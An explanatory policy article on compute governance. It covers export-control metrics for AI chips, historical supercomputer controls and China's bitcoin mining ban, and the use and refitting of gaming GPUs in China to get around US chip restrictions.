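# Widely sold and resold AI chips as a source of unlicensed computing power

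## AI chips, compute licences and the actors outside them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through computing hardware. Governments practise it mainly by restricting who may buy advanced chips and by imposing legal duties on models trained with large amounts of computation. Researchers have also proposed registers of chips, reports on large data centres and treaties that would cap the size of training runs. Most of these measures are based on the assumption that the hardware that matters is in a small number of very large facilities, but much AI-capable hardware is elsewhere. Shops sell graphics cards that can run AI models, dealers resell servers in small lots, and volunteers pool machines over the internet to train models together. Such diffuse hardware, spread over many owners and places in lots too small to stand out, may give actors outside the rules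 some of the capability that control of large facilities would deny them. How much it gives them depends first on whether they want to train a model or run one, because the two tasks have very different hardware requirements.

### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. A computer multiplies these numbers with an input and adds up the results, layer after layer, to produce an output such as the next word of a text. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. An ordinary processor works through a few instructions at a time, very fast. A graphics processor (GPU), originally designed to compute the colours of millions of pixels simultaneously, has thousands of small arithmetic units. Nvidia, the largest designer of GPUs, lists 21,760 of these units in its RTX 5090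 gaming card, together with 680 "tensor cores" that only multiply blocks of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to multiply blocks of numbers. Many accelerators were developed from graphics processors and are still called GPUs.

Developers use the chips to train, fine-tune and run models. In training, also called pre-training, the computer processes an enormous amount of data, repeatedly measuring the model's errors and slightly adjusting its parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, to add a skill or change its behaviour. Running the model, called inference, computes answers without changing the parameters. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that answering hundreds of millions of users can take far more in total than the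 training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training and serving advanced models at scale takes tens of thousands. Anyone who obtains a finished model therefore avoids the large amount of computation needed to train it, and anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model without stealing them or needing a licence.

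### From the gaming card to the cluster

Gaming cards, and the desktop machines that hold one or two of them, are at the bottom of the range. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review. It has 32 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 575 watts. Memory is often the tighter limit for AI work. A parameter stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so the card can hold a model of at most 16 billion parameters at that precision, which would leave no room for working data.

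Data-centre chips such as Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 cost far more than gaming cards, and companies usually buy them in servers of eight, though sometimes singly. Their arithmetic units are closely related to those in gaming cards. In slides presented at the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia (2025) described the gaming and data-centre versions of its Blackwell generation as the same architecture. The higher price goes into the memory and links around the arithmetic units. The data-centre version in the slides has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, nine times the memory of the gaming card, and links of 1,800 gigabytes per second that let 72 chips in a rack work almost as one.

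Large clusters join thousands of such servers in one building or campus. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s and calculate that it would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Such a building needs permits and a grid connection, and can cost up to several billion dollars.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and TPP

Engineers measure the size of a computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They measure the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds* compares the FLOP in a training run to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second to its speed. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

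US export law uses a measure of its own, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the office of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers' data sheets already count both, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. Where a chip offers several precisions the highest result counts, and the exporter must leave out the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. A chip reaches the rule's main threshold of 4,800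 with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 at 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Nvidia treats the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, as equal in peak arithmetic speed, so the H100 has the same TPP. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, performs 838 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 419 trillion at 16 bits, and both figures give a TPP of 6,704. On this measure, one RTX 5090 equals 0.42 of an H100.

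That ratio overstates the card's speed for training. The card's 16-bit figure assumes that it also keeps running totals at 16 bits, which is too imprecise for most training. With 32-bit totals, which the H100 figure already assumes, Nvidia's specification for the card drops to 209.5 trillion operations per second. For training, the card is therefore closer to a fifth as fast as an H100, and its smaller memory and slower links limit it further.

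| Hardware | H100-equivalents by TPP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 0.42 | 575 watts |
| One server with eight H100s | 8 | 10.2 kilowatts |
| Cluster of 20,000 H100s | 20,000 | over 25 megawatts |

The H100 is no longer a leading chip. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra at 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000, nearly four times that of the H100.

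### Three things that "licence" can mean

An export licence is permission to ship a particular product to a particular buyer. Under the 2023 rule, a chip needs a licence for China and a list of other destinations if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if it reaches 1,600 on a small enough area of silicon. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips. The rule excludes chips below 4,800 that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, so at that level the marketing can decide a chip's legal status. The RTX 5080, with a TPP of about 3,600, falls outside the control for this reason. The RTX 5090 and the older RTX 4090 (about 5,285) exceed 4,800, and for such cards the rule created an exception under which the seller notifies the government.

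TPP also sets the upper limit on chips that may go to China with permission. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review, but Blackwell Ultra does not. Sellers must have the chips tested by an independent US laboratory, and their shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what they have sold for use in the United States.

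Duties on developers apply to models and do not restrict chip purchases. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. In either case, the developer supplies the figure. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has established an independent technical way to check it.

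A developer whose hardware delivers 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed would need about 2,900 H100s to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and about 29,000 to reach 10^26. On the same assumptions, the European threshold would require nearly 14,000 RTX 5090s, even if slow links between the cards did not reduce their speed.

A compute licence can also mean registration, which is mostly a proposal. The owner of a cluster would have to declare it, or a developer would have to register before using one. Executive Order 14110 included such a requirement for clusters in a single data centre with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would register before getting access to large-scale computing, and the companies that rent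 it out would check that they had. Some proposals set a much lower threshold, in one case sixteen H100s.

### Why chips are governable, and where that weakens

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating computing power because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms have these properties to a much lesser degree, because anyone with a copy can make another.

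AI hardware is hardest to detect when it is spread across many places. A 25-megawatt building shows up in satellite images and in the electricity company's records. Twenty gaming cards draw about as much power as one eight-chip server and can fit in a spare room. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training spread over many sites could make computing power harder to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that cut the traffic between sites up to 500-fold, enough for some runs to use ordinary internet connections.

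A chip is excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can stop others from using it. A cloud company, for example, can cut off a customer within minutes. But each sale gives this power to the new owner, and a government that approved the first sale has no comparable control over the third. Ansari observes that export controls assume the ability to check how a buyer uses the chips, detect diversion through other countries and stop a restricted party from combining many weaker chips, but don't provide any of these abilities.

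Quantity can be measured only in part. Each card still has a data sheet, and its TPP is as easy to calculate as an H100's. But nobody can work out the total without knowing who owns which cards and which machines are working together.

Wide sale and resale do least to weaken controls that rely on the concentration of chip manufacturing. The UN board says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC also makes the RTX 5090, a gaming card. A control at the factory would therefore reach future gaming cards as readily as data-centre chips, but it would not affect chips already sold and in use.

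The UN board also lists a more basic premise, that advanced AI needs a lot of computing power. The premise still holds for training at the frontier. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change where the chips can be located but do not reduce how many a training run needs. The premise is much weaker for using a model that someone else has trained. Sastry and colleagues concede that controlling computing power will be less effective against small deployments, especially once a developer has released the weights.

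### Four actors outside the rules

Ansari sorts the adversaries of hardware controls into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. For widely sold and resold chips, it makes sense to group adversaries by the rule they are evading as well, since two states with equal resources may need quite different things.

A state or large firm under export controls wants to train and serve models that compete with the best, which takes tens of thousands of H100-equivalents. It usually has no reason to hide the data centre, which its own government may be paying for. Its difficulty is getting the chips across a border. Small batches help only if there are many of them, since the 29,000 H100s in the calculation above would fill more than 3,600 servers.

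A state that cheats on a treaty may already own plenty of chips, but it has to hide their use from inspectors and foreign intelligence services. It also controls land, power stations and police. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could place a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way. The number of chips the state needs depends on the treaty's limit. About 3,000 undeclared H100s would exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months.

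A company avoiding a domestic rule can buy or rent its hardware openly. It tries to make a training run appear to fall below a threshold, or to hide the run from the regulator. One method, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring", is to divide a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole. The providers could detect this more easily if they shared information. The company might also rent capacity in a country without the rule. It still needs thousands of chips to cross the European threshold in a reasonable time, and unlike a state, it can be fined.

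A small group or an individual has perhaps one to twenty gaming cards. Twenty RTX 5090s would have cost about $40,000 at the launch price. Running for a full year on the assumptions used above, they would perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or around half of one per cent of the EU threshold. Such a group could not train a frontier model, but it may be able to run or fine-tune a released one. No export licence, training threshold or existing register would prevent this if the cards were bought in a domestic shop. *The role of compute thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, the group would need a sixteenth of the computation to reach a given level of performance.

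## Two earlier attempts to control widely sold computers

Governments have twice tried to control computing power that was also on general sale. The United States restricted exports of high-performance computers throughout the 1990s, while ordinary office machines were catching up with them. That case is mainly about where to draw a licensing line when cheap products keep improving. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021 and then had to find machines already in use across the country.

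### Export limits on fast computers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States required official approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT and concentrated on high-end machines, where it cooperated with Japan, the other main supplier. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the two governments at first controlled a list of about ten of the fastest machines. In 1991 they switched to a performance limit of 195 MTOPS.

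MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP today, exporters calculated it from a machine's specifications. By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was already building desktop workstations that exceeded the MTOPS limit, and when President Clinton visited the company, an employee challenged him to raise it.

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel.

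| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in the third tier |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in the third tier |
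| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in the third tier |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. In a report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) wrote that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Any of them would have met the 1994 definition of a supercomputer.

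Some controlled machines also reached forbidden buyers. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a Sun Microsystems computer that a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold without a licence in 1997 to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons centre. The Sun machine went back to the United States, and Russia moved the IBM machines to a commercial computing centre after two years of negotiations. In both cases American officials knew which computers they wanted returned. Routine checks were harder to keep up, and by January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 end-use inspections.

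### The controllability test

In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman and colleagues reduced the export policy to three premises: some important military tasks need fast computers, some hostile countries can carry out those tasks, and the computers have features that make control possible. The third premise sets the floor for any threshold at the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control at a tolerable cost. The first sets the ceiling at the lowest performance required for a task worth denying to those countries. If the floor rises above the ceiling, the policy no longer has a purpose.

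In mid-1995 *Building on the Basics* put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and found groups of military applications starting at about 7,000 and 10,000. It projected that the floor would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. According to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry, the study was much of the basis for the changes Clinton announced in October 1995, which led to the 1996 limits.

To locate the floor, Goodman and colleagues looked at the following features, and treated controllability as a matter of degree:

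- **Size.** Small machines are easy to move and need no special rooms, cooling or power supply.
- **Price.** Below about half a million dollars, a university department or a company division could buy a system from its own budget, so the market was much larger. It grew again at $100,000 to $200,000.
- **Number installed.** Manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
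- **Sales channels.** A manufacturer that delivers directly knows its customers. When it sells in bulk to dealers, no single company follows a machine from factory to user.
- **Scalability.** If customers can add processors themselves, a small, legal system can become a restricted one without the seller's knowledge.
- **Age.** Older machines go to second-hand markets. The study treated a model as uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped.

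The Silicon Graphics Challenge, a server with up to 36 processors, was among the most powerful systems to fail the test in 1995. Several thousand were in use, many sold through dealers. Silicon Graphics was confident it knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each now contained.

The study also weakens a common argument for controlling AI chips, that few companies make them. Nearly all the microprocessors in these systems came from American companies or their foreign licensees, but this did little to make the controls effective because the same processors went into ordinary workstations sold worldwide. India, which had found the safeguards on an imported Cray supercomputer too restrictive, built its own Param machine from 64 commercially available processors.

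### Clusters and the General Accounting Office

A cluster is a group of computers that work on one problem over a network. Software divides the problem into parts, each computer calculates its part, and the computers exchange results where one part depends on another. Each computer can be below the export limit while the cluster is far above it. Goodman and colleagues saw little chance of controlling clusters because they consisted of ordinary workstations, standard network equipment and free software.

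But they declined to base the export limit on what clusters could do. Cluster networks were ten to a hundred times worse than a supercomputer's internal connections in both bandwidth and delay. Clusters did well on "replicated" problems such as image analysis, in which each machine repeats the same calculation on different data, but poorly on weather prediction, where neighbouring parts of the model constantly affect one another.

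Clusters had improved a great deal by 2000, when the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called them ineffective because they covered individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many unrestricted ones. Builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, said that people in China and India had the necessary skills, though running a cluster was harder than building one.

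The figure of 70,000 overstates what such a cluster could do. GAO itself warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because this ignores the time they spend distributing work and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some military problems could not be divided among machines, so limits on individual machines might still have had some effect on them.

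GAO also criticized how the government chose its limits. The president's report on the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of 172 known military uses at or below the new level, and did not disclose that clusters had already exceeded that level. The limit was slightly above the rating of an eight-processor computer that the industry expected to sell widely in early 2001. The 2002 limit similarly anticipated a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, but this time the government gave up control before wide sales forced it to. GAO later found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a server, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*.

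GAO collected twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the system, most of which would have done nothing about clusters. One idea was to restrict the network equipment that links computers, but officials and manufacturers said this equipment was already cheap and available worldwide. Another was to tag exported machines and monitor them remotely. Officials objected that owners would have to cooperate and could tamper with the tags.

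In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This measure, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), multiplied a computer's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 weighted trillion operations per second, which a vector machine reached at a peak of 0.83 trillion and a machine with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The bureau said the limit took account of the clusters China had already built. The bureau thus stopped trying to control widely available hardware and kept control of specialised machines, which few companies made and few customers bought.

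The new formula also left out low-precision arithmetic. Cheap processors had started to perform it for multimedia, which had inflated their ratings. TPP counts it again because AI models run well at low precision. Gaming cards are good at low-precision arithmetic, which is one reason some exceed today's export limits.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a guessing contest. Computers run one number after another through a fixed formula, and the first to get a sufficiently rare result earns new coins. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second. Most miners join a pool, which hands out the work and divides the earnings among its members.

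The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the computing power used to mine bitcoin. ForkLog reported that its estimate for China fell from over 65 per cent in April 2020 to 46 per cent in April 2021. China began a crackdown on mining in May 2021 and banned it in June. The estimate fell to zero in July and August, then rose to 22.3 per cent in September, according to TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban* (2022). In January 2022 the centre put China's share at 21.11 per cent, second only to that of the United States.

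The centre produces these numbers by combining reports from partner mining pools on where their miners appear to be (South China Morning Post, *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, 2022). Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* (2022) lists BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC among the partners. The sample leaves out other pools, and a miner who connects through a proxy server in another country appears to be in that country.

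The reported zero is hard to believe, because miners could hardly have shut down everything and then rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity within weeks. The Cambridge researchers thought many had probably kept mining in secret behind foreign proxies, and had later felt safe enough to use local ones. If so, the September jump was largely a change in how miners connected. A country's share can also fall because mining grows faster elsewhere, and The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) notes that China's share was already declining before the crackdown.

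The ban did have a large effect. The network's total hash rate, which does not depend on location data, plunged afterwards, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026). Still, about a fifth of the world's mining was in China half a year later, much of it apparently at small, scattered sites. Industry estimates since then are lower. A Russian mining company quoted in Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте* (2026) put China's share at about 14 per cent at the end of 2025, and the data service Hashrate Index put it at 12 per cent in 2026. These estimates use other methods, so they do not establish a trend. None of the figures separates sites that the authorities failed to find from sites that local officials knew about and tolerated.

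### The test applied to AI hardware

The features that Goodman and colleagues examined give quite different results for a gaming card, a server and a large cluster.

| | RTX 5090 gaming card | Server with eight H100s | Cluster of 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in a desktop computer | Fits in a rack; 10.2 kilowatts | A large building; over 25 megawatts |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | A few hundred thousand dollars | Roughly $500 million to $1 billion for the servers |
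| Number installed | Far too many to track | 2,500 in one such cluster alone | Few enough to list |
| Sales channels | Shops and private resale | Server makers, dealers and resellers | Mostly direct contracts |
| Scalability | Owner can add cards, with slow links | Owner can network several servers | Needs more power and building work |
| Controllability | Very low | Low to moderate | High |

The eight-chip server is in much the same position as the Challenge in 1995. It costs less than half a million dollars, passes through dealers and runs for years without help from its maker. The H100 first shipped in 2022, so it is also well past the two years that a second-hand market should take to form, according to the study. The difficulty now is that the server's location may be unknown, although its power is known from the day of sale. Silicon Graphics had the opposite problem, because it knew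 where its machines were but not how powerful they had become.

A large cluster is controllable only while it stays together. Its owner can sell it as 2,500 separate servers, each as hard to track as any other server.

### Where the comparisons fail

In the 1990s, the computing power needed for the tasks that the controls were meant to prevent stayed mostly the same while computers improved. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and once cheap machines passed that level, export limits could no longer deny anyone the computing power for such a design. Developers of leading AI models, however, keep using more computation for training, so mass-market hardware can improve every year and still not catch up. For a fixed level of AI capability, though, mass-market hardware does catch up, as it did in the 1990s, and better algorithms make this happen sooner.

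The mining ban is a poor guide to training for a different reason. Miners need to exchange almost no data with each other, so a thousand machines in separate garages make as many guesses as a thousand in one hall. In the simplest form of training on many machines, each holds a copy of the model and works on different data, and after every step they all exchange corrections to every parameter. A model of 16 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 32 gigabytes of corrections. Nvidia's fastest links, at 1,800 gigabytes per second, could carry this in about a fiftieth of a second, while an internet connection of one gigabit per second would need more than four minutes for each of a training run's many thousands of steps. Newer methods, such as those behind the model Covenant-72B, send much less data, but machines training a model from separate places must still exchange more than miners do.

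Running a finished model is much closer to mining. If the model fits on one machine, a hundred machines can answer a hundred users without exchanging data.

Scattered AI hardware would be harder to find than miners were, for two reasons. Most bitcoin miners use chips that can do nothing else, so an inspector who finds a room full of them knows what they are for, whereas gaming cards have many ordinary uses. Miners must also send their results to a public network to be paid, usually through a pool, which is how the Cambridge researchers counted them. Someone who trains or runs a model privately does not have to report to anyone, so no comparable count would be possible.

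## Gaming cards in China

US export rules are looser for gaming cards than for data-centre chips of the same speed, and Chinese AI developers have used the cards in place of chips they cannot buy. A small laboratory can do useful work with a few dozen of them. The cards' value to a state or large firm that wants to compete with the best American developers depends on how many it can collect and how well they work together.

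### The licence exception

Cards such as the RTX 5090 can go to China without a licence under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It excludes chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more if they are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew the exception carried a risk. It intended the exception for chips less powerful than the leading ones but which a well-resourced actor could still use to train large AI systems.

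According to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment. The notice includes the chip's TPP, its performance density (TPP relative to the area of silicon) and a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designs and markets the chip. BIS then either confirms the exception or requires a licence application. The exception does not cover buyers who need a licence because of who they are or how they intend to use the chips.

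Meeting the technical conditions does not guarantee approval. *BIS clarifies notification and licensing requirements*, a law firm's analysis, explains that BIS also considers the quantity and the end user, and can still require a licence. BIS's *License exceptions* limits each notification to one end user and does not allow a distributor to be a party. Although the exception is meant for consumer products, these limits suit a company ordering a thousand cards for itself better than a wholesaler supplying a thousand gamers. These limits help explain why Nvidia makes separate, slower cards for Chinese shops.

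The performance-density limit in the 2023 rule was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted data-centre chip with several smaller ones. It does not apply to gaming chips with a total processing performance below 4,800, so the rule allows buyers to collect large numbers of RTX 5080s.

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 opened another route in principle. The RTX 5090 is far below the review's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, and BIS expressly counts gaming cards' type of memory towards the bandwidth limit. But the review covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes refusal for shipments to China from other countries, so a card shipped to China directly from a factory elsewhere in Asia would not qualify.

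### The top cards in late 2026

Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its best gaming card for China. The RTX 4090 exceeded the 2023 limit, so the company made the RTX 4090 D, which falls just within it, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*. The next generation included an RTX 5090 D with the full 32 gigabytes of memory. The United States tightened its rules soon after the launch and ended sales of that card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia humilié ?*. Nvidia then released the RTX 5090 D V2. Telepolis' *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA* reports that the company cut the memory to 24 gigabytes and narrowed the memory connection from 512 to 384 bits to make the card less attractive for AI.

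Chinese customs put Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 on a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The Financial Times cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. The hardware site HKEPC also reported that manufacturers had received a customs notice. However, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the card maker Colorful denied there had ever been a ban. Colorful launched new versions of the V2 in June. Both accounts could be true if customs refused new imports while shops could still sell cards already in the country, but nobody has confirmed this.

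| Card | Memory | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | Above the US limit; needs a licence or the exception |
| RTX 4090 D | 24 GB | Designed to stay below the US limit |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Above the US limit; needs a licence or the exception |
| RTX 5090 D | 32 GB | US rules ended sales soon after its launch |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 24 GB | Complies with US rules; Chinese import ban reported and disputed |
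| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | Below the US limit; best card officially on sale if the ban is real |

China's government has also refused to let its AI companies buy the H200, a much stronger data-centre chip that Washington approved for export. It wants them to buy Chinese chips instead. A gaming card therefore now has to be acceptable to both the US government, which is trying to limit China's computing power, and the Chinese government, which is trying to create demand for Chinese manufacturers.

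### Refitted cards

Chinese workshops convert gaming cards for AI work by moving the graphics chip to a new circuit board with more memory, or by rebuilding the card in a shape that fits a server. The new shape matters because a large gaming card is designed for use alone in a roomy desktop case, whereas servers hold several cards side by side and push air through them in one direction.

According to Telepolis, workshops have increased the V2's memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. This more than reverses Nvidia's cut from 32 gigabytes, which was meant to discourage AI use. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest model that fits on the card rises from 12 billion to 24 billion parameters, not counting the memory needed for working data. The refit does not speed up the chip's arithmetic, so its TPP, which does not measure memory, stays the same.

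The number of refitted cards is unknown. The evidence comes mainly from visits to workshops and goods on sale. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and repair shops that salvage valuable parts from the dead circuit boards of banned cards. The online retailer JD.com briefly listed the V2 and other banned Nvidia products on a page of "GPUs for AI", then removed the page after press coverage. The evidence suggests an established trade, but it could involve thousands of cards or hundreds of thousands. Salvage also makes the installed base harder to estimate, because the chip from a broken card can be reused on another board.

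### What gaming cards lack

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the hardware also stores a correction, a more precise copy and two running averages for each one. An RTX 5090 can therefore hold all of this for about 2 billion parameters, and an H100, with 80 gigabytes, for about 5 billion. A model of 70 billion parameters would fill 35 RTX 5090s or 14 H100s, not counting working data.

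Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, is about 1,800 gigabytes per second on the RTX 5090 and 3,350 on the H100. A chip's arithmetic units sit idle when its memory can't supply data as fast as they can process it.

The RTX 5090 lacks Nvidia's dedicated chip-to-chip connection, so it communicates with other cards through the computer's ordinary expansion slot, at no more than about 128 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Nvidia's fastest data-centre links are fourteen times as fast. A large model has to be divided among many cards, which exchange intermediate results throughout each training step, so slow links leave the cards waiting for data.

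Gaming cards also use more electricity than H100s for the same work. Matching one H100 in training takes nearly five RTX 5090s, which would draw about 2,700 watts, compared with about 1,300 for an H100 and its share of the server. A hundred thousand of these cards would need more than 57 megawatts, over twice as much as the cluster of 20,000 H100s described earlier. A building that holds that many is as conspicuous as any large data centre, so gaming cards at that scale are no longer diffuse hardware.

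The remaining handicap is contractual, because Nvidia's licence for the driver (the software that operates the card) prohibits using gaming cards in data centres. A company that breaks the licence may lose warranty cover and technical support, but this does little to deter buyers of smuggled or refitted cards, who probably have neither.

### The IAPS stockpile simulation

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates what China could gain by deliberately stockpiling gaming cards. The study, which predates the release of GPT-5, simulated purchases up to 2035 and used published research and interviews with specialists in distributed computing to estimate how well the cards would perform.

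In the baseline scenario, Chinese buyers import cards legally, but slowly enough not to provoke stricter controls. IAPS considers this likely if restrictions on Chinese chip manufacturing largely succeed and US policy on gaming cards stays much the same. In the massive-investment scenario, buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thinks this implausible, because BIS would probably respond, and uses it as an upper bound. In the improved-enforcement scenario, buyers have less legal access to cards and must get some through illicit trade.

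A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number by roughly two thirds. IAPS estimates that a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and has three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. In large training runs, however, it expects data-centre chips to be about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035.

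IAPS concludes that the stockpile could be used to replicate GPT-4 quickly. Within five years, it could supply the computation that IAPS then expected GPT-5 to need. A rough calculation supports the GPT-4 conclusion. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 100,000 RTX 5090s would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, several times the roughly 2 × 10^25 in published estimates for GPT-4. Even if slow links halved that speed, the total would still exceed those estimates.

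But the stockpile would not let China keep up with the leading developers, and would probably amount to a fifth or less of the computing power that IAPS forecast from Chinese-made AI chips. But if export controls held back Chinese factories, as the baseline scenario requires, the domestic total would be smaller and the gaming cards would matter more. IAPS expects the incentive to stockpile to depend mainly on the supply of Chinese chips, and also on how easily buyers can smuggle data-centre chips or rent them abroad.

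### The forecasts against events

Gaming cards have lost much of their price advantage. The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at launch, so matching the training speed of one H100 cost about $9,400. An H100 bought for a large cluster cost about $25,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server, so gaming cards were three to five times cheaper, close to the range in the study. Lautier's *RTX 5090 : les États-Unis traquent la contrebande de GPU jusqu'à la caisse* reports that American resellers were asking $6,000 to $11,000 for an RTX 5090 by October 2026. At those prices, matching an H100 costs $28,000 to $52,000, not counting the computers that hold the cards. Hardwareluxx's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* reports a similar rise in Germany and attributes it to the memory shortage and to demand for the card's 32 gigabytes of memory for AI.

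Even so, gaming cards are still of use to Chinese buyers, who cannot get data-centre chips at ordinary prices either. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* that black-market prices in China for Nvidia's restricted Blackwell products had doubled by June 2026. High prices for both kinds of chip suggest that Chinese manufacturers have not yet met demand. IAPS expected interest in gaming cards to continue in that situation.

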